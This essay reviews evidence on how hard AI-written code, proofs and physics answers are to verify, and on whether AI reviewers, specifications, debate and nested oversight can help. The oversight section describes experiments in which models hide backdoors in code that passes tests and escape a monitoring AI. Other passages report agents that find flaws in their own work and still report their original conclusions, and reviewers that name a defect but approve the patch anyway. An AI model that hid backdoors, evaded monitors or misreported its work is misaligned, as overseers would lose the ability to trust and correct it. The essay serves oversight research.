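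### Surveys of developers

In a survey by Sonar, whose business benefits from worries about AI-written code, 61% of developers said that AI produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said that AI-written code is harder to review than their colleagues' code.

In a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a media and events company for engineering leaders, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. Some of the others may have been fairly confident, so the result doesn't show that three quarters had trouble understanding AI-written code. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to understanding, as Scalabrino and colleagues found.

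The results of these surveys are reasonably consistent with those of the survey by Newman and colleagues. A substantial minority of developers find AI-written code harder to check. But the developers were comparing it with human-written code, or with the past, so their answers don't show whether a stronger model's code is harder to check than a weaker one's.

### A theory built from developers' accounts

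Agarwal and colleagues could not tell from their records why review was changing, so they studied what developers write about it. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance and randomly sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models labelled the claims and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

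The researchers present the theory as a set of hypotheses. Some of the documents are marketing by companies that sell review tools, and language models may have written others. A claim that appears in a hundred blog posts may also come from people repeating each other. The theory is still useful because it separates three things that people often confuse: how much attention a reviewer gives a change, how many of its faults they find, and how quickly they finish.

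It claims that polished code, which looks clean and conventional, makes reviewers less attentive, so they approve faster and miss more. One practitioner wrote, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones." A reviewer who made an effort to stay alert could avoid the problem if polish works only by reducing attention, but effort isn't always enough. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' experiment misled programmers who had not become careless.

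The claim about lost intent is that no person decided why the code is the way it is, so reviewers have nobody to ask. They have to work out its purpose from the code, which takes longer and is tiring. Even attentive reviewers may miss faults because they don't know what the code was supposed to do. Human-written code can have the same problem, since the people who wrote it leave projects or forget their reasons. The problem may also be fairly easy to reduce. Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request after feedback if its description included a plan. This is only a correlation, but researchers could test the idea by showing half of a group of reviewers the agent's original instructions and comparing how many faults each half found.

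According to the theory, scepticism is a partial remedy. Reviewers who distrust AI-written code should read it more closely and find more faults, though more slowly. The experimental evidence is mixed. Knowing that an AI wrote the code helped the students in Tang and colleagues' study, but Singh and colleagues detected no effect of an AI label.

Several of the relationships form feedback loops. A growing workload leads reviewers to skim, and reviewers who skim learn less about the project, which makes the next change harder to judge. They also get less practice writing code, which many developers think is how people learn to review it. Concentrating on the overall design instead of individual lines doesn't necessarily help, because even an attentive reviewer can then lose track of how the code works. These effects could take years to develop, and most of the data on agents' pull requests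 cover less than a year.

The theory does not include the capability of the model that wrote the code as a separate factor. But developers said they became more sceptical when an AI's output varied unpredictably in quality, so if stronger models write more polished and consistent code, reviewers should become less sceptical and read it less closely. That would raise *m*, though the models would also make fewer mistakes.

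## Mathematics and physics: results checked by proof software or by experts

Mathematics, unlike the project records, provides a way to tell which outputs are wrong. A proof is either valid or invalid, and software can often determine which. AI also became far better at mathematics during 2026, so if greater capability always made work harder to verify, the effect should appear in mathematics.

### How a proof checker works

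A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small component called the kernel must then accept the proof (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The kernel checks the millionth line as strictly as the first, so an error is no more likely to go undetected in a long or ugly proof than in a short one.

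The kernel itself can have bugs. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several independently written kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four extra ones. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushed to check it with one of these, con-leche.

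### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the paper's claim. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

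That slip would come to light quickly, because the kernel would reject any proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. For example, a statement about all natural numbers below zero is true and trivial to prove because there are no such numbers. A successful check therefore shows that the formal statement is true, but not that it is the statement someone meant to prove.

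For most theorems, a mathematician who knows Lean can spot such mistakes easily. Spotting them is much harder when the statement depends on concepts that Lean's carefully checked library, Mathlib, does not yet define. The company Axiom had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

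The best evidence that this statement is right is that the system proved it. If a definition had accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false. The proof is therefore good evidence that no group is missing, but it is weaker evidence that no extra groups were let in, because a looser definition would have made the theorem easier to prove. Still, reading 5,600 lines of definitions is far less work than reading the whole proof.

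Even running the checker can be difficult. Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean and asked the post's author to look at it. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Formal proofs are long because Lean requires steps that people skip. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). One well-known proof relies on a computer being able to combine strings of bits quickly. This is so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it in an earlier account of the proof, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. Fortnow gave this as a reason why OpenAI had not formalized a major result about computer memory, but later added an update because OpenAI had since posted a Lean proof.

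With better models, this kind of checking takes much less work. The large Lean projects that Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) needed teams of volunteers. By November 2026, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a frontier model subscription could use to verify their own papers. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that formalizing everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

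### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

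About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the withdrawn ones did. OpenAI had cautioned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). But Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result is right. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so the danger is mainly that readers will assume the Lean code covers more than it does.

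Three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code contain errors. All three came from one mistake, so people had found one independent error in a day, and nobody could have read 400 research papers in that time. The number of errors found that quickly depends mostly on how much people had read. The Xena post, written five weeks later, still mentions only three withdrawals. This is mildly reassuring, because mathematicians had good reason to look for mistakes in results that affected their own work.

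A random sample would be more informative. If experts carefully checked 100 of the 400 papers and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or about 12 faulty papers. Xena reports that by mid-November nobody had systematically done even the easier check of whether the Lean code proved what the papers said, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

Mathematicians also complained that the papers were badly written. Fortnow replies in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that early versions of human proofs are often messy too. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, but then couldn't explain the intuition behind it to an adviser. Fortnow understood the result years later, through a different proof. Readers of a difficult AI proof have an advantage because they can ask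 a model to explain the step where they are stuck. Fortnow also thinks Claude writes up results better than OpenAI's model does.

The manuscripts therefore created a large backlog of reading, and better models both added to it and helped people work through it. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

### A proof that became readable later

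Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. It says that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the number of variables. Ignoring smaller factors and a constant in the exponent, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

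2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)).

The exponent divided by *n* is log log *n* / √(log *n*), which approaches zero as *n* grows and so eventually falls below any *c*. But it shrinks extremely slowly: with base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶ and still 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The result could therefore be confirmed only by a proof, not by running the algorithm on real formulas.

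OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper. That week, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the argument himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Anthropic released its own refutation, also formalized in Lean. The preprint site hosting Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it as mainly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts".

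People soon understood the proof. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that were simpler but gave weaker bounds, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to learn the argument. By late November, Siggy had outlined the proof on a general-interest blog (*The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, 2026). Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass then published an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages. They said that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore approaches and formalize sketches (quoted in Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

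People can thus be certain of a result before its proof is readable, and someone other than its author can make it readable, much as Kim and Lee gave that task to a separate model. But this was one of the best-known hypotheses in computer science, and leading experts dropped other work to study it. An obscure result among the 372 may wait much longer for a simple proof, or never get one.

### When the answer key is wrong

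Physics has no equivalent of Lean for most of its calculations, so experts usually check them by comparing answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each problem required a numerical answer that would be hard to guess, and each AI agent had one attempt at it.

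With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Astra missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involved some play on the wording.

The paper has a little evidence on whether stronger models' errors are harder to spot. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Chandra and colleagues call Opus's errors subtle. But of its four failures, one produced no valid answer and another was on the problem that no model solved. The other two were a mistake about how fast a series converges and the use of starting data from a related paper instead of the data in the question.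 These two cases fit the idea that obvious errors disappear first, but they are too few to establish it.

Astra's score was initially lower than 49 because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they had corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), reports that when the researchers showed Astra the human answers, it still responded that they were wrong. Suvrat Raju, who helped lead the project, does not plan a second edition.

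Disagreement with Astra revealed these errors. If a model and an expert made the same mistake, their answers would match and nobody would recheck them. This could happen, because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger problem in existing benchmarks. Physicists reviewed four of these benchmarks, examining the 250 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They traced 143 cases to a faulty question or reference answer and 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, for instance because the answer was in a different but equivalent form. Only 12, about 5%, were errors by the model on a sound question. The model may have made mistakes on some of the faulty questions, but the original scores were clearly far too low. On the physics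 part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts, the model's score rose from 47% to 79% after the physicists removed flawed questions and corrected the grading.

### Why this matters for miss rates

A wrong answer key can also make human reviewers look worse than they are. If the key marks a correct output as wrong, a reviewer who correctly accepts that output is recorded as having missed an error. This happens more often as models improve, because there are more correct outputs for the key to mislabel and fewer real errors.

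Suppose reviewers truly accept 30% of wrong outputs (*m* = 0.3) and 90% of correct ones (*a* = 0.9), whichever model did the work. Suppose also that the key mislabels a share *e* of correct outputs as wrong but makes no other mistakes. The wrong-acceptance rate that the experiment measures is then

((1 − *c*)*m* + *cea*) / ((1 − *c*) + *ce*).

If *e* is 5%, the results are as follows.

| Share of outputs that are correct, *c* | True wrong-acceptance rate | Measured rate |
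|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 34% |
| 90% | 30% | 49% |
| 98% | 30% | 73% |

Reviewers are equally good in all three rows, yet the measured rate more than doubles. A researcher could easily mistake this for proof that stronger models' errors are harder to see. Experiments with planted faults, such as the one by Braz and colleagues, mostly avoid the problem because the researchers know which faults they planted. An experiment that compares models' natural mistakes would be vulnerable to it, so the researchers would need to recheck every output that the key marks as wrong and a random sample of those it marks as right.

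Experts face a related difficulty outside experiments. Suppose an expert and a model do the same 50 calculations, and the expert gets four wrong while the model gets a different one wrong. If the expert overrules the model whenever they disagree, the expert will reject four correct answers to catch one wrong one. It would be better to redo the calculation when they disagree.

### Specifications for software

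Developers can also use Lean to prove facts about programs. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a talk by Lean's creator, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean code that passed the library's tests, then proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Compression suits this approach because its main requirement is short: decompressing a compressed file must return the original. This requirement is still incomplete, because a program that left every file unchanged would meet it.

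Con-leche, the proof checker that people used on the Riemann hypothesis, is a more demanding example. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The specification requires, roughly, that everything con-leche accepts be consistent with standard set theory. A checker that rejected every proof would also meet this specification. The evidence that con-leche accepts good proofs comes from running it, and it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

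The proof doesn't cover the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions are unlikely to share a compiler bug, so if both accept a proof, that is strong evidence that it is valid.

Most programs have no specification this short. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in Lean. Its developer proved a few properties but relied on ordinary test suites to check that the whole site worked. Asking whether such an app can be correct by construction, the developer answered "partly". Writing down everything users expect of a website would be hard, and a reviewer would then have to check the resulting long specification for mistakes and omissions.

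For small functions, the specification may be no shorter than the code. The `can_merge` function in the section on code metrics allows a merge if the tests passed, someone approved the change and there are no conflicts. A specification would list the same three conditions, and proving that the code satisfies them would be easy. But the proof would not show that the function lets developers approve their own agents' work, which GitHub's rule on required approvals is meant to prevent. A reviewer would have to notice that a fourth condition is missing, which is no easier when reading the specification than when reading the code.

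## Whether AI reviewers can make up for human limits

Most code has no short specification that a proof checker could use, so someone still has to read it. If people lack the time or skill to read everything that models write, other models might do some of the reading. AI reviewers cost little to run, don't get tired, and improve along with the models whose work they check. But they can miss faults, report faults that don't exist, or make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

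### Critics that help people find mistakes

In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), models pointed out flaws in summaries, and people who read these critiques found flaws much more often. Larger models were better at critiquing, and size improved their critiques more than their summaries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a further finding from the project that larger models' outputs were also harder to critique. Whether outputs become harder to verify overall therefore depends on whether the difficulty of critiquing them grows faster than models' ability to critique.

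Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

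CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, their reviews were much more thorough than those of people working alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own reviews, but they had fewer false alarms. The contractors mainly helped by removing bad comments, and they added new ones less often. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that a second person preferred critiques by a contractor working with CriticGPT to those by a person working alone more than 60% of the time.

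McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave ratings that low to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly overstates how much the critic helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

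### Reviewers with access to the whole project

CriticGPT was given only short pieces of code. By late 2025, OpenAI had an AI reviewer that could search a whole project and run its code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms.

They deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. A comment is worth making if the time it is expected to save by catching a real bug exceeds the time needed to check it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5, and the trust lost to a false alarm is as bad as losing another 10. The reviewer should then comment if it puts the chance of a real bug at 21% or more. For a minor issue that would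 waste only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%.

The reviewer's comments led to code changes 53% of the time on human-written pull requests and 46% of the time on those written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. In a separate test on known issues, the reviewer found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's, and reducing its computing budget hurt its performance more on Codex's code. This is some evidence that faults in AI-written code are harder for an AI reviewer to find. But the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so the difficulty may come from shared blind spots rather than from AI-written code in general. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code.

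### Noticing a defect and accepting it anyway

An AI reviewer is most useful on patches that already pass their tests. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used, but the researchers labelled 55 wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests called SWE-ABS.

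Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole project and run code, but could not see the official fix or the stricter tests.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
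| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

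More effort reduced the wrong-acceptance rate, *m*, for every model, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. At high effort, Opus caught only three more wrong patches than Haiku, which cost about a fifteenth as much. The researchers report that the stricter tests reject 16.7% of agents' passing patches for Django. If that many incoming patches are wrong, Opus at medium effort lowers the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to 9.1%. That is a useful improvement for nine cents a patch, but many of the accepted patches would still be wrong.

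The true miss rates may be lower, because the stricter tests sometimes demand more than the issue asked for. A language model judged that only 6 of the 55 patches counted as wrong had failed tests of behaviour the issue clearly required, while 32 had failed tests of behaviour it did not require. Opus at medium or high effort accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32. As in the physics benchmarks, a faulty answer key can make reviewers look worse than they are. But six patches are far too few to show how good these reviewers are.

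The models often named the defect that made a patch wrong but accepted the patch anyway. Across all nine settings, this happened in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. In all reviews of wrong patches, including rejections, the models named the defect 52% of the time, but they both named it and rejected the patch only 29% of the time. Their instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. A team that looks only at the verdict would miss these warnings.

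Agents also fail to act on flaws they find in their own work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) cites a study of 800 agent runs. The most common failure, in 82.5% of the analyses, was that the agent identified a flaw and reported its original conclusion anyway.

### Catching more by rejecting more

A reviewer can almost always catch more defects if it also rejects more good work. In Zhou's pipeline, agents write tools to analyse data from X-ray telescopes. Each tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by a model from a different company. The reviewer receives the code and the written brief for the tool.

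Zhou planted 65 defects, such as invented values, a flipped sign and a confusion of degrees with radians. Automatic checks stopped 18 of them, leaving 47 for the reviewer. Zhou tested eight models as the reviewer on these 47 defects and on 69 changes without planted defects. The models missed between 1 and 16 of the defects (2% to 34%) and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 defect-free changes.

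GPT-5.6 Sol was among the stricter reviewers, with 46 defects caught and 40 false rejections. If one change in ten were defective, only about one in six of its rejections would concern a defective change. But most of its objections to the other changes had some basis. The GPT models always complained that the tests were inadequate, and Zhou found that most of these complaints identified real weaknesses. Still, a strict reviewer can keep work from being finished. Three of ten attempts to write one tool with Claude Sonnet 5 failed because the agent ran out of submissions while the reviewer still had objections.

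GPT-5.6 Sol's miss rate of 2% is far below the Claude reviewers' 45% or more, but the two tests were very different. Zhou's reviewers could compare the code with a detailed brief, while the Claude reviewers had only the text of a bug report. Zhou also took 11 of the defects from objections that the pipeline's reviewer had raised in earlier work, which favours defects that AI reviewers can detect. The faults in the Django patches were real agent errors that ordinary tests had missed.

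### Shared blind spots

As with two human reviewers, a second AI reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same things as the first. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the wrong outputs, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrong outputs (*m* = 0.4) and their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), 16% of wrong outputs would get past both. This rises to 28% if *ρ* is 0.5, and to 40% if they miss exactly the same outputs, since the second reviewer then catches nothing the first missed.

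The results of the Claude study give a rough value for *ρ*. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes were independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same patches. Both accepted 21, which makes *ρ* about 0.57. Some of this overlap may come from tests that required more than the issue asked for, since any sensible reviewer would accept a patch that does everything the issue asks for.

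The same problem can arise between a reviewer and the author. If a model introduces a bug because it doesn't know a rule, a reviewer with similar training may not know it either. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%.

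It is unclear how much of this gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than the author's own model.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reviewer's skill mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 attempted 116 programming contest problems, and each model then reviewed both models' programs. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final version. The table shows how many programs passed the hidden tests.

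| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 considerably improved its own programs when it reviewed them, so a reviewer with the author's blind spots can still be useful. But it made Claude's programs worse, repairing 3 and breaking 13. The best use of review was to have Claude review GPT-5.5's programs, but a program produced that way cost $0.44 and was slightly less likely to pass than one Claude wrote alone for $0.23.

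Shared blind spots may become more of a problem as models improve. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If this also holds for code review, a second model will catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve, though there will be fewer mistakes to catch.

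### Checking code against a specification

Using a different model to review the code doesn't help if neither model has a specification of what the code should do. Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review without a specification is circular, because the reviewer can compare the code only with itself. Zietsman proposes a set of executable examples that specify what the code must do in given situations. A program runs the examples, and the code fails if any result is wrong.

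Zietsman ran three small experiments, each using five functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, every time, but did less well on bugs that break a convention in a specialist field. In the third experiment, four AI reviewers, including Amazon Q, which also runs on a Claude model, made five attempts to find each bug of this second kind.

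| What the buggy function handles | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

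The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude marked the swapped values as correct in all five attempts, while Gemini caught the error each time, so a reviewer from another company would have helped. No model had learned the rule about diagnosis codes, so adding more reviewers from this group would not have helped.

The executable examples caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them to target bugs whose location was already known. A real specification might omit the case that matters. The experiments show that a specification can supply knowledge that models lack, but not how often real specifications do.

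Zietsman's 25 attempts per model are closer to five observations than to 25, because most results were 0 or 5 out of 5. The same problem undid a result in Kwon's *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026). Kwon compared several AI review systems on eight pieces of code with planted defects, running each system three times per piece. One system that made two passes over the code found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, versus 14 of 24 for a single pass. A standard test gave *p* = 0.017, which researchers would usually report as significant.

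But that test assumes 24 independent runs, and the three runs on the same code usually had the same result. When Kwon treated each piece of code as one observation, *p* rose to 0.0625. The two-pass system had done better on five pieces and worse on none. If the systems were equally good, a 5–0 split in either direction would happen by chance with a probability of 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625. In a comparison with an outside tool, another apparently significant result, *p* rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon had too few cases to detect any but a very large effect, so a second pass may still help.

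### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

These experiments test today's reviewers on today's code. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap between the overseer and the overseen model grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. A Guard with rating *E*ᴳ beats a Houdini with rating *E*ᴴ with probability

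1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400)).

A Guard with an equal rating therefore wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

A model's rating in the game depends on its general capability, which Engels and colleagues measure by its Chatbot Arena rating. Models below some minimum capability can't play effectively, so their game ratings stay low. Above that minimum, the game rating rises linearly with general capability. It levels off once models play as well as the game allows, as any competent player does at noughts and crosses. The slope of the line can differ between Guards and Houdinis. If the Guard's slope is steeper, oversight gets easier when both become more capable by the same amount.

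The researchers fitted such lines to four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one secret killer.
- In Debate, a judge (the Guard) reads an argument between two models that defend opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from a monitoring AI, and another model narrates what happens.

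They then used the lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

For example, suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally capable Houdini, that both slopes are 1, and that the target model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. In a single step, the Houdini's extra capability cancels the Guard's advantage, and the Guard wins 50% of the time. In two steps of 200 points, the Guard has a 76% chance of winning each step and a 58% chance of winning both. With three steps, the chance of winning all of them is 56%. If the Guard had no initial advantage, splitting the gap into two steps would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

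With the best number of steps, the fitted lines give the following results for a 400-point gap in general capability.

| Game | Steeper slope | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than those of the other three games, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally becomes less likely as the gap widens.

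The percentages come from extending fitted lines, and the models were only playing roles that the researchers had assigned, so the percentages don't estimate how often people would lose control of a real AI system. Nested oversight also assumes that a Houdini can be trusted once a Guard has beaten it, but a Guard's win in a game of Mafia doesn't show that. The more useful result is that better models helped the overseer more in three games but the attacker more in Backdoor Code, so the balance between the two sides depends on the task.

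Backdoor Code also reports that stronger Houdinis won more often because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those from weaker models. A model can therefore get more bad code past a reviewer without getting better at hiding it. This result may not hold for subtler attacks, because the backdoors were simple and people could often have spotted them easily.

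### Debate with human judges

Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. A single adviser can mislead a judge by leaving things out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes earlier experiments in which many judges went wrong because a lone adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point that evidence out.

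In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge saw only one debate, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

| What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
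|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| A single adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both improvements with debate were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), while the single adviser made no significant difference. However, the individual judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. Based on the percentages, there were about 92 of them, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Debate corrected some false beliefs but did not make individual judges reliable. The paper also says that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant.

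Debate had less consistent effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite significant. Letting several AI judges vote or confer did not significantly help. These results matter because a developer supervising millions of outputs will want to use AI judges rather than people.

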